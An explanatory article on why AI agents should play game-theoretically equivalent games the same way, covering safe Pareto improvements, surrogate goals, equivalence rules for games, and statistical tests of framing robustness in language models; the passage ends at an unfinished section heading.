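# Making AI agents play equivalent games the same way: canonical game forms, solvers and consistency training

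## Why equivalent games should be played the same way

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on everyone's choices. The simplest way to write down such a situation is the normal form, a table of the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number for how much a player values a result, which may or may not be money. AI agents built on language models rarely see a strategic problem as a table. They read about it in text, such as an email from a supplier or a threat from a competitor, and many different texts can describe the same table. A framing effect occurs when a decision-maker's choice changes with the wording even though the players, actions and payoffs stay the same.

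Framing effects can lead an agent that bargains on someone's behalf to make occasional poor decisions. More seriously, they can undermine some proposals for making conflict between AI agents less destructive, above all safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals, because these proposals assume that an agent plays equivalent games in equivalent ways.

### Games, equilibria and isomorphism

In the game of Chicken two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, the row player's first:

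| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Chicken has two equilibria without randomising, in which one driver dares and the other swerves, and a third in which each driver dares with probability 1/6. The payoff table doesn't determine which of the three the drivers should play, and if each aims for their favourite, they will crash. Choosing among equilibria is called equilibrium selection, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider this problem unsolved and probably unsolvable.

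Now suppose someone renames the two actions and replaces every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5. If both drivers dare, they crash and get −2 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 3. If both swerve, they get 4 each. The strategic problem stays the same. A driver who expects the other to dare still does better to swerve, and in the randomised equilibrium each driver still dares with probability 1/6.

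The two games are isomorphic. A game isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of each player's actions in one game with that player's actions in the other, such that for every player *i* there are constants *m*ᵢ > 0 and *b*ᵢ with

new payoff to *i* = *m*ᵢ × old payoff to *i* + *b*ᵢ

in every pair of matched outcomes. Rescaling by a positive number and adding a constant leaves a player's ranking of outcomes alone, and also the ranking of gambles over outcomes, so the equilibria carry over from one game to the other. Payoff-equivalent framings, two descriptions that present the same players, actions and payoffs in different words or labels, are the plainest case, with *m* = 1 and *b* = 0. An agent's framing robustness is the degree to which its choice probabilities stay the same across such framings once the actions have been matched up. There are finer kinds of equivalence, which take in such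 things as the order of moves, but this one is enough to state the proposals.

### The demand game

The standard example of a safe Pareto improvement comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert between them in which geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with an army or without one. DM and RM stand for demanding and refraining with the military, DL and RL for demanding and refraining with only the country's leader. If both countries raise an army, the payoffs are these, with Aliceland picking the row:

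| | DM | RM |
|---|---|---|
| **DM** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RM** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither raises an army, the payoffs follow the same pattern, except that when both leaders demand the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1. If only one country is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, whatever either demands.

One action strictly dominates another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Both military actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones, since an armed country can always invade an unarmed one. Removing the unarmed actions leaves the game in the table, which is much like Chicken, with war in place of the crash.

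Each parliament appoints a commission to make the choice, trusts its judgement, and by default tells it to do the best it can for the country. Neither parliament knows what the commissions will do. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands with probability 1/4, so war would break out one time in sixteen. But the commissions might both aim for some other equilibrium, or each might aim for a different one.

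Agreeing on an outcome instead of holding the contest may not be easier for the parliaments, because whether a deal beats the default depends on what each side thinks the default would be. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that in Chicken, both players may expect to dare while the other swerves. Each then expects a payoff of 5, and no deal can satisfy both, because the payoffs in the table never add up to more than 6. Either player also has a reason to feign this confidence.

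Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution leaves the contest in place and changes what the commissions fight with. Each parliament tells its commission to choose only between DL and RL, so that nobody raises an army, and to value the results according to a new table:

| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The new table differs from the countries' real payoffs in only one entry. If both leaders demand the desert, each country gets 1, but the commissions must treat this outcome as if it were as bad as a war. The parliaments could enforce this by paying the commissions according to the new table. Each instruction must also apply only if the other parliament gives a matching one, with DM as the fallback. Otherwise one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5.

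If the commissions play the new game as they would have played the old one, there are four cases:

| Under the default instructions | Under the new instructions | Real payoffs before | Real payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | DL, DL | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | DL, RL | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | RL, DL | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | RL, RL | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and each gains 4 where there would have been a war. The new instructions are therefore a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change to the agents' game that leaves no principal (here, no parliament) worse off however the original game would have been played. The parliaments don't need to know how likely each of the four rows is. They do need to be confident that, in every row, commissions that would have reached the outcome on the left would reach the one beside it under the new instructions.

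### The two outcome correspondences

That confidence has to come from an assumption about the commissions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) treat the players' behaviour in all possible games as a single unknown policy that maps each game to an outcome. An outcome correspondence is a claim about how the policy's outcome in one game relates to its outcome in another, for instance that if the first game would end in war, the second would end in a clash of leaders. The argument for the demand game needs two such claims, one at each step.

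1. **Removing strictly dominated actions does not change play.** This takes the argument from the full game, with four actions for each country, to the armed game, in which only DM and RM remain. The assumption has two parts: the commissions never choose DL or RL in the original game, and they choose between DM and RM exactly as they would if the unarmed options had never existed.
2. **Isomorphic games are played isomorphically.** This takes the argument from the armed game to the new one. The matching sends DM to DL and RM to RL, and the payoffs the commissions work with are identical, so a commission that would have demanded with an army now demands with a leader.

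Put together, the two steps give the four rows above. What remains is to compare the real payoffs in each row, which is arithmetic.

The first assumption is common in game theory, though Oesterheld and Conitzer restrict it to play in which the commissions cannot make further binding commitments or meet repeatedly. The second assumption is only that play follows some isomorphism between the two games. Rock–Paper–Scissors shows why it can't require play to follow every isomorphism. The game is isomorphic to itself with Rock in the place of Paper, Paper in the place of Scissors and Scissors in the place of Rock, so a player would have to play Rock and Paper at once. Following one isomorphism is enough for the argument, because if one isomorphism between two games improves every outcome for the principals, they all do.

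The more serious objection to the second assumption goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people coordinate on focal points, options that stand out because of their labels or setting. If labels guide play, relabelling a game can change its outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that context that matters should count as part of the game's description, in which case the assumption either does not apply or applies only if the context is translated too. They assume in their theorems that there is no such context.

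This is hard to assume in advance for a language model. The model reads the words "military" and "leader" along with the payoffs, and it learned associations with both words in training. Suppose the commissions are two such models, and that under the default instructions they would have played (DM, RM), which gives Aliceland 2. If the word "leader" makes Aliceland's model more deferential and Bobbesia's bolder, they may play (RL, DL) in the new game, which gives Aliceland 0. The new instructions would then have made Aliceland worse off, even though every payoff in the table was correct.

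An agent can satisfy both assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative has a book with one page for each class of isomorphic games, and that each page names one action. The representative strikes out the dominated actions, finds the page for the game that remains, translates the action on that page into the game's own labels and plays it. Isomorphic games lead to the same page, so their wording doesn't affect how the representative plays.

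### Surrogate goals

The demand game requires both sides to change their instructions. With a surrogate goal, one side can make most of the changes alone. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later. Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describes an agent that comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the goal does not interfere with the agent's ordinary business, but an extortionist can now threaten to make one instead of threatening someone's life.

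*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more commercial example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice, a competitor, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market (the default threat). Bob therefore gives his agent the additional goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the $100 instead (the surrogate threat), which costs her the same and is just as likely to succeed. The agent may still give in, in which case Bob loses the market as before. But if it refuses and Alice carries out the surrogate threat, Bob is unharmed.

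Alice has to believe that the agent really has the new goal, or she will go on threatening advertisements. She also needs a reason to switch, since an agent that treats both threats alike leaves her indifferent between them. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* suggests making a surrogate threat work as well as a default threat that would cost the threatener very slightly more to carry out. Threatening to burn $99 would then work as well for Alice as threatening to spend $100 on advertising. DiGiovanni calls a target with this property concession-equivalent: for any demand, it is equally likely to concede to either threat. This is the second outcome correspondence again, applied to an agent that responds to threats rather than to a game written out as a table.

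### What happens when the agent treats the two threats differently

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and bring Alice $200, that the advertisements would cost Alice $100 and do Bob $300 of damage, and that Alice carries out any threat the agent rejects. The expected results per threat are:

| Threat | Chance that the agent concedes | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 60% | +$80 | −$240 |
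| Burning $100 | 60% | +$80 | −$120 |
| Burning $100 | 30% | −$10 | −$60 |
| Advertisements | 30% | −$10 | −$270 |

If an agent concedes to each threat 60% of the time, the surrogate goal works as intended. Alice does as well as before, and Bob's expected loss halves.

Now suppose the agent concedes 60% of the time to the default threat but only 30% of the time to the surrogate threat. Switching to the surrogate threat would turn Alice's expected gain of $80 into a loss of $10. If she knows the two rates, she will keep threatening advertisements, so Bob is back at −$240 and his surrogate goal doesn't protect him. Baumann calls this kind of change threatener-hostile and warns that threateners may punish agents for adopting it by targeting what the principal actually cares about.

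If the figures are reversed, so that the agent concedes 30% of the time to the default threat and 60% to the surrogate threat, Bob is worse off. Because his agent seldom concedes to the default threat, Alice would expect to lose $10 by threatening advertisements and has no reason to try. She expects to gain $80 from the surrogate threat, so she makes it, and Bob's expected loss rises from nothing to $120. If Alice were going to threaten him either way, Bob would still come out ahead on these numbers. He would not if the advertisements did him less than about $86 of damage, because the extra concessions would then cost him more than the advertisements he avoided.

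For language models, the first kind of failure looks more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues tested several remedies on 101 scenarios with paired threats. They worry that a model that knows it faces a surrogate threat may be less inclined to give in, since no real harm will come to the user. They also suspect that explaining surrogate goals in the prompt could shift the model towards the style of a game theory text and so influence its decision.

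There are three kinds of remedy. The first is to translate each situation into an explicit game and put that game in canonical form, the one version chosen to represent all games equivalent to it, so the agent receives the same input however the situation was worded. The second is to pass the explicit game to a solver, a conventional program that computes a strategy from the payoffs, so the language model no longer chooses the strategy. The third is consistency training, which fine-tunes the model to respond the same way to descriptions that differ only in ways meant to be irrelevant.

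## Deciding which differences the agent should ignore

All three remedies need a rule for deciding when two games count as the same. This rule, called an equivalence relation, sorts games into classes, and the agent should play all the games in a class the same way. If the rule groups too few games together, the agent can still react to wording that its principal considers irrelevant, and if it groups too many, the agent will ignore differences its principal cares about.

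### Renaming actions and swapping players

Under the narrowest useful rule, two games are equivalent if they differ only in the names of the actions. For example, replacing "military" with "leader" in the demand game, while keeping the payoffs the same, produces an equivalent game. An agent that ignores names loses any information they carry about the other player's likely choice, which can range from none to a great deal.

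A slightly wider rule also lets the players change places. Ham (2011), in *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games*, matches players as well as actions, so the row player of one game can correspond to the column player of another. Ham calls the matching a strict isomorphism if every payoff stays the same. Under this rule, a negotiation is the same game whether the buyer picks the row and the seller the column or the other way round, so it would be odd for an agent to bargain differently in the two versions.

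This rule can lower the agents' payoffs in symmetric games. Swapping the drivers in Chicken gives back the same game, so an agent that ignores which driver it is must dare with the same probability in either position. The only equilibrium available to two such agents is the randomised one, in which each dares with probability 1/6. They crash one time in 36, and each has an expected payoff of about 2.67. If they instead follow a convention that the driver going uphill dares and the other swerves, they never crash, and an agent that drives uphill half the time averages 3.

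### Rescaling the payoffs

Safe Pareto improvements rely on isomorphisms that also allow each player's payoffs to be multiplied by a positive factor and shifted by a constant, as when a contract states prices in cents instead of dollars. Ham calls this a cardinal isomorphism and proves that no other kind of change in payoffs preserves every player's preferences over randomised strategies. An agent that cares only about its own principal's payoff loses nothing by ignoring the change.

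Ham's ordinal isomorphism would lose information because it preserves only each player's ranking of the outcomes. The rule is attractive because it leaves few classes. Ham cites a count of 144 for two-player games with two actions each and no ties. But changing the payoff for a crash in Chicken from −9 to −999 leaves the ranking the same, so an agent using this rule would treat the two games alike, even though the probability of daring in the randomised equilibrium falls from 1/6 to 1/501.

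There is another way to widen the rule, which is to let the constant depend on what the other players do:

new payoff to *i* = *m*ᵢ × old payoff to *i* + *b*ᵢ(the other players' actions)

Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, call this a positive affine transformation. Player *i* has no influence over the added term, so it never affects which of *i*'s own actions is best. It can affect a great deal else. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better to defect whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection:

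| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now subtract 2 from each player's payoff whenever the other player cooperates:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting still gains each player exactly 1, whatever the other does. But mutual defection is now the best outcome for both, so there is no dilemma. An agent that treated these two games as the same could not tell whether the players would gain by agreeing to cooperate. A safe Pareto improvement depends on such comparisons of outcomes, so for that purpose the constant has to be the same in every cell of a player's table.

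### Deleting dominated actions

The next rule treats a game as equivalent to what remains after removing strictly dominated actions. This step reduced the demand game from four actions to two. Tewolde and Conitzer give a pair of games that shows what such removal can lose. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma above. The other, the Quality game, differs only in that the column player gets 1 instead of 3 when the row player cooperates and the column player defects. It can model a seller choosing between good and bad quality while a customer decides whether to buy.

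In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Quality game, the row player's first action is strictly dominated. Once that action is deleted, the column player does best to defect in the first game and not to buy in the second, so the two games reduce to the same outcome. But the column player's best response differs if the row player takes the dominated action anyway, by mistake or to keep a promise. The column player should still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2, but should buy in the Quality game, for 2 instead of 1. An agent that had already deleted the dominated action could not tell these cases apart.

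### Preserving best responses or equilibria

A theorist who cares only about optimal play could go wider still. Two games are best-response equivalent if, for every belief about what the others will do, the same actions are best in both. Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, illustrate how much this leaves out with a symmetric game in which *x* and *y* can be any positive numbers. The table gives a player's own payoff, with the opponent's action in the columns:

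| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | *x* | −*x* | −2*x* |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −2*y* | −*y* | *y* |

The best responses are the same whatever *x* and *y* are. Suppose a player thinks the opponent will choose A, B and C with probabilities 40%, 20% and 40%. Action B has the highest expected payoff, 0, while A's is −0.6*x* and C's is −0.6*y*. With *x* = 1 and *y* = 10, choosing C by mistake loses ten times as much as choosing A. A player who never errs can ignore this, but a language model samples its answers, so it will sometimes take an action other than the best one, and which one it takes matters to its principal. Morris and Ui point out that some work on players who choose imperfectly needs the stricter, positive affine equivalence.

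Under the broadest rule, two games are equivalent if they have the same Nash equilibria. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Quality game are equivalent by this rule because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of each, but they are not best-response equivalent.

It might still be useful to transform payoffs in a way that always preserves the equilibria. Tewolde and Conitzer study which separable transformations do this for every game. A separable transformation replaces each payoff with a function of that payoff alone. The function may differ between players and between cells, and need not be continuous. They prove that a separable transformation preserves the set of Nash equilibria in every game exactly when it is positive affine, and that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for preserving best responses in every game.

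The proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Take a game in which everyone gets the same payoff everywhere. Every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, and must remain one. So the function applied to a player's payoffs cannot depend on that player's own action.
2. Give one player arbitrary payoffs and all the others constant ones. The others are content with anything, so a combination is an equilibrium exactly when the one player is making a best response. Preserving equilibria therefore means preserving best responses.
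3. Let an opponent randomise evenly between two actions. The player now weighs a gain in one column against a loss in the other. For the choice to survive whatever the payoffs are, equal gains must stay equal, wherever they lie on the scale and in whichever column. Only straight lines with the same positive slope do this.

Cubing all the payoffs, for example, keeps their order, but in Chicken the four payoffs become −729, 1, 27 and 125, and the probability of daring in the randomised equilibrium drops from about 17% to about 12%. Compressing large payoffs with a logarithm, or capping them, before showing them to an agent can also change the equilibrium.

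The theorem concerns rules that work in every game, but two particular games can have the same best responses without a positive affine link. Tewolde and Conitzer repeat an example by Liu in which one player has three actions and the opponent has two. The player's three actions have payoffs of (6, 0), (0, 6) and (4, 4) in one game, and (6, 0), (2, 5) and (4, 4) in the other, where each pair lists the payoffs against the opponent's first and second actions. In both games, the first action is best if the opponent's first action has a probability of at least 2/3, the second is best if that probability is at most 1/3, and the third is best in between. Tewolde and Conitzer prove that deciding whether two three-player games have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to do it efficiently in all cases. Checking for a positive affine link is easy by comparison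 once someone has matched up the actions.

### Reducing a game tree to a table

The rules so far compare tables, but many strategic situations have an order of moves. The extensive form records this as a tree, with who moves when and what each player knows at that point. To reduce the tree to normal form, one lists every complete plan a player could follow and enters the result of each combination of plans. Suppose a newcomer decides whether to enter a market, and the incumbent, having seen the decision, either starts a price war or shares the market:

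| | Fight if the newcomer enters | Share if the newcomer enters |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| **Stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The table has two equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In one, the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares the market. In the other, the threat of a price war keeps the newcomer out. The tree gives a reason to dismiss the second: once the newcomer has entered, fighting costs the incumbent 2, so the threat is not credible. If the firms decided simultaneously, the table would be the same but this argument would not apply.

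If an agent that receives threats ignores the order of moves, it loses one of the main ways to judge which threats to believe. The case for ignoring the order is that a player who can plan ahead could commit to a complete plan before the game begins, and then only the plans matter. But few negotiators can make such a commitment.

### Comparisons between players

Rescaling each player's payoffs separately is harmless to an agent that pursues one principal's interests. It is not harmless to an agent that also weighs how the others fare. Suppose two agents must settle on the same plan, X or Y, or get nothing:

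| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

X gives the row player 6 and the column player 2, and Y gives each player 3. An agent that maximizes the total payoff prefers X, which yields 8 rather than 6. An agent that maximizes the smaller payoff prefers Y, where it is 3 rather than 2. If the column player's payoffs are multiplied by 10, X gives 6 and 20, and Y gives 3 and 30. The first agent now prefers Y, where the total is 33 rather than 26, and the second prefers X, where the smaller payoff is 6 rather than 3. Both agents reverse their choice, although the two games are isomorphic.

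An agent of either kind therefore has good reason to reject this invariance. An agent that maximises the total should ignore a change of scale only when the same factor applies to everyone. For an agent that looks after the worse-off player, the added constant must be the same for everyone too. John Nash's bargaining solution avoids the problem by multiplying the players' gains over what they would get without agreement. The product is 12 for X and 9 for Y before the change, and 120 and 90 after it, so X ranks first both times. But the product is a different standard from total welfare or equality, and a principal who wants one of those would be wrong to adopt it just because it is invariant. Safe Pareto improvements don't raise the issue, because they compare each principal's payoff only with that principal's own payoff in another outcome.

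### When the frame is information

The main objection to making agents ignore names and stories is that these can be evidence of what the other players are likely to do or what the principal really wants.

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group played it as the "Wall Street Game" and half as the "Community Game". The name affected how often players cooperated, both in the first round and overall, far more than forecasters had expected. Forecasts based on the players' reputations did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

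In a single round with the payoffs above, this would not give a selfish player a reason to change course, since defecting is better whatever the other player does. Over several rounds, it can. Suppose there are five rounds, and the opponent either always defects or starts by cooperating and then copies the player's last move. Always defecting earns 5 against the first type and 7 against the second. Cooperating at first, copying the opponent until the last round and then defecting earns 4 and 11. This second plan has a higher expected payoff if the chance of facing a copier is above 1/5. If the word "Community" raises that chance from 10% to 40%, an agent that ignores the word will always defect when the second plan would be better.

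The effect of a frame also depends on who the people are. In *The Janus Face of Cooperation*, Walkowitz and Goerg (2007) gave Palestinian and Israeli subjects a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could choose how much to cooperate, and presented the same decision both positively and negatively. The Palestinian subjects cooperated substantially more under the positive presentation, while the presentation made no observable difference among the Israeli subjects. This result and the poor forecasts in *The Name of the Game* are reasons to estimate framing effects from the behaviour of the people concerned rather than from the agent's own sense of what a word suggests.

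A story can also change the payoffs. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma table is in dollars, and the other player is a friend whose every dollar is worth *a* dollars to the principal. If the friend cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2*a* to the principal and defecting is worth 3. If the friend defects, cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*. When *a* is above one half, cooperating is better in both cases, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

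The usual reply, which Oesterheld and Conitzer also make, is that facts of this kind belong in the description of the game. The friend's welfare goes into the payoffs, and the effect of the name goes into the agent's beliefs about the other player. The agent should then treat two situations alike if the payoffs and beliefs match. This works well for these two examples, but someone could use it to defend any inconsistency by claiming that a change of wording had changed the agent's beliefs. That claim should count only if there is evidence, independent of the agent's own reaction, that the wording affects how others behave.

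### A game with nothing but labels to go on

A pure coordination game is a harder test of this reply. Two players each name a side of a coin, and each gets 1 if they match:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Swapping heads and tails for both players leaves the game unchanged. Ham calls a mapping like this, from a game to itself, an automorphism. An agent that ignores names entirely has no reason to prefer either side, so it must choose each half the time, and two such agents match half the time. With ten options, they would match one time in ten. People do much better. When Schelling asked an informal sample the coin question, most chose heads.

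The payoffs can't represent the advantage of heads, because neither player prefers heads to tails. An agent's beliefs can represent it if the other player is a person, since people tend to say heads. But when two agents both ignore labels, each correctly expects the other to choose at random, so neither has a reason to favor heads. The reply therefore holds for an agent playing with people who respond to labels, but fails if designers make every player ignore them. The agents need to keep a label that both can see and share a rule for using it, such as picking the option that comes first alphabetically. Renaming the options may then change which one they choose, but they will still match.

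Both agents also have to notice the same label. In the economist Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory, a player's options depend on the features that come to the player's mind. For example, two players might try to pick the same block from a set of three red and seven blue ones, where one of the blue blocks has a faint scratch. A player who sees only the colours does best to pick a red block, and will match another such player one time in three. A player who sees the scratch can also pick the scratched block. If everyone who notices the scratch picks that block and everyone else picks a red one, the scratched block gives a better chance of matching when the probability that the other player has noticed it is above 1/4. Two copies of one language model may well detect the same features, but models from different developers may not.

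### Sorting the features of a situation

A designer can apply these distinctions one feature at a time:

1. **Payoff-relevant.** Hold everyone's actions fixed and change the feature. If the principal would now rank the outcomes, or gambles over them, differently, write the feature into the payoffs. If the principal cares about totals or fairness, fix a common unit for all players as well.
2. **Belief-relevant.** If the payoffs stay the same, check whether the feature changes what the other players know, can do later or are likely to choose, on evidence about those players. If so, record it as a probability or in the order of moves. Where the players only need to match, keep the label and state the rule for using it.
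3. **Irrelevant.** If a feature does neither, the agent's choice probabilities should stay the same when it changes.

Alice can threaten Bob with advertisements or threaten to burn $100, and his agent's surrogate goal makes it count either one as a $300 loss. Whether her message arrives as a polite letter or a blunt text is irrelevant if that reveals nothing about her intentions. Whether she would carry out the threat is belief-relevant. Leaving the market costs Bob $200, so the agent should concede only if it thinks the chance that she follows through is above 2/3. If Alice carries out 80% of her threats to advertise but only 50% of her threats to burn money, the agent should concede to the first kind and refuse the second. Training away that difference would remove a sound judgement about Alice.

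## Measuring how far an agent is from invariance

Once a designer has decided which features of a situation are irrelevant, the next step is to check whether the agent ignores them. Because a language model samples its answers, one answer to each version isn't enough, and the test has to compare how often the agent makes each choice:

1. **Write matched framings.** Describe one game in several payoff-equivalent ways. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a base prompt for each game and 40 rewrites, produced largely with ChatGPT, that change only the story and surface wording.
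2. **Sample choices.** Put each framing to the agent many times, always in a fresh conversation and with the same model version and settings.
3. **Map the actions back.** If "hold the price" in one story and "split the bill" in another both stand for cooperating, record both as cooperation. Decide beforehand how to count refusals and unclear answers, since one framing may produce more of them than another.
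4. **Compare the distributions.** Work out how often the agent chose each action under each framing, and measure how far apart the results are.

The first step is easy to get wrong because a rewrite can change the information the model has. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to a story raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered play that maximises total welfare by 10.6 points. These changes are a pure framing effect only if the models could already work out the payoffs from the story.

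### A robustness score

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define a score based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let *p* and *q* be the agent's choice probabilities under two framings, and let *m* be the average of the two. Then

D(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ *p*(*a*) log₂[*p*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)] + ½ Σ *q*(*a*) log₂[*q*(*a*)/*m*(*a*)]

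where each sum runs over the actions *a*, and an action with probability zero adds nothing. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The robustness score for a game is

R = 1 − (the largest D between any two framings)

so an agent gets a perfect 1 only if its choice probabilities are the same under every framing.

For example, GPT-4's cooperation rate in a Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.000 when the story was a business meeting and 0.987 when it was a chat between friends. The average distribution is 0.4935 for cooperating and 0.5065 for defecting. The sum for the business story is log₂(1/0.5065) = 0.981. The sum for the friends story is 0.987 × log₂(0.987/0.4935) + 0.013 × log₂(0.013/0.5065) = 0.918. Averaging the two sums gives D = 0.95, so R is about 0.05.

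The score penalizes moderate gaps much less. Bob's surrogate goal stopped protecting him when his agent conceded to 60% of default threats but only 30% of surrogate threats, yet R is 0.93 for those two rates, which looks reassuring. A designer should therefore report the rates as well, and decide how large a gap is acceptable based on how much it would harm the principal.

The GPT-4 rates come from *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four games in five social settings, with 300 runs per combination. All three models, long since replaced by newer ones, cooperated more when the players were friends. GPT-4 often justified this by citing the long-term relationship, even though the game description gave no such reason.

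The paper by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues is more useful for its definition than as evidence about current agents, because they ran no models themselves. They read approximate cooperation rates off the published charts for two of the five settings, then shrank the effects by an arbitrary 30% to be conservative. Without this reduction, their average score across the three models would be about 0.69 instead of 0.78.

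### Why a raw difference misleads

Sampling noise makes an agent look less consistent than it is. Suppose an agent concedes exactly half the time under each of two framings. With 20 samples per framing, the squared difference between the observed rates averages 0.025, which is what a real gap of about 16 percentage points would produce without noise. Averaging over more scenarios doesn't remove this error, because squared differences are never negative and can't cancel out.

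The robustness score has the same problem, and more severely, because it takes the largest divergence over all pairs of prompts. A base prompt and 40 rewrites form 820 pairs, and the pair that differs most will differ partly by chance.

In their tests of surrogate threats, Oesterheld and colleagues correct for the noise. If *x* and *y* are the observed shares of concessions in *n* independent samples of each framing, their estimate of the true squared difference is

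(*x* − *y*)² − *x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* − 1) − *y*(1 − *y*)/(*n* − 1)

On average, the observed squared difference equals the true squared difference plus the variances of *x* and *y*. The last two terms estimate those variances, so subtracting them gives an unbiased estimate.

Suppose an agent concedes 12 times out of 20 under one framing and 9 times out of 20 under the other. The rates are 0.60 and 0.45, and the squared difference is 0.0225. Subtracting the two corrections, 0.24/19 = 0.0126 and 0.2475/19 = 0.0130, leaves about −0.003. An unbiased estimate of a squared difference sometimes falls below zero when the true value is close to zero, even though the true value can't be negative. Here, the negative estimate means that the observed gap of 15 points is no larger than noise would typically produce, so there is no detectable difference between the framings.

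That doesn't show that the two rates are equal, because a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a gap of 16 points in the opposite direction to 46 points in the observed direction. These 40 answers therefore can't rule out the kind of failure that hurt Bob. With 200 samples per framing and the same observed rates, the estimate would be 0.020, equivalent to a gap of about 14 points. Averaging the estimate over many scenarios also improves precision. Negative values must stay in that average, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

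### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number produces an isomorphic game, so in theory it should not change play at all. That is harder to dispute than for a change of story, which could arguably affect a decision. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested payoff scaling on five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma about a criminal interrogation, with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The experiment covered five languages and every pairing of a "cooperative" and a "selfish" persona, with 10,000 games in total.

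| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

The highest of ten observed rates will almost always exceed the lowest, even if scale has no effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the range after each shuffle. The shuffled ranges were rarely as wide as the real ones (p ≤ 0.0025 for every model).

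Changing the stakes also moved the models in different directions. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as the stakes rose. Average cooperation across the five models varied by only 15 points, less than it did for three of them individually. The effect of the personas also depended on the scale of the stakes. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

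The prediction of zero holds only if the agent cares about nothing but the stated penalties. The interrogation story and the persona could give it other motives, which wouldn't grow with the numbers. But an agent that put a fixed value on loyalty would cooperate most when the penalties were tiny, and Grok and GPT did the reverse. Most of the change occurs at or below the original scale, so the models may be reacting to decimals such as 0.06 rather than to low stakes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Haiku, Nano and Flash-Lite are also their developers' smaller models, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would behave.

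### Rewording a vote

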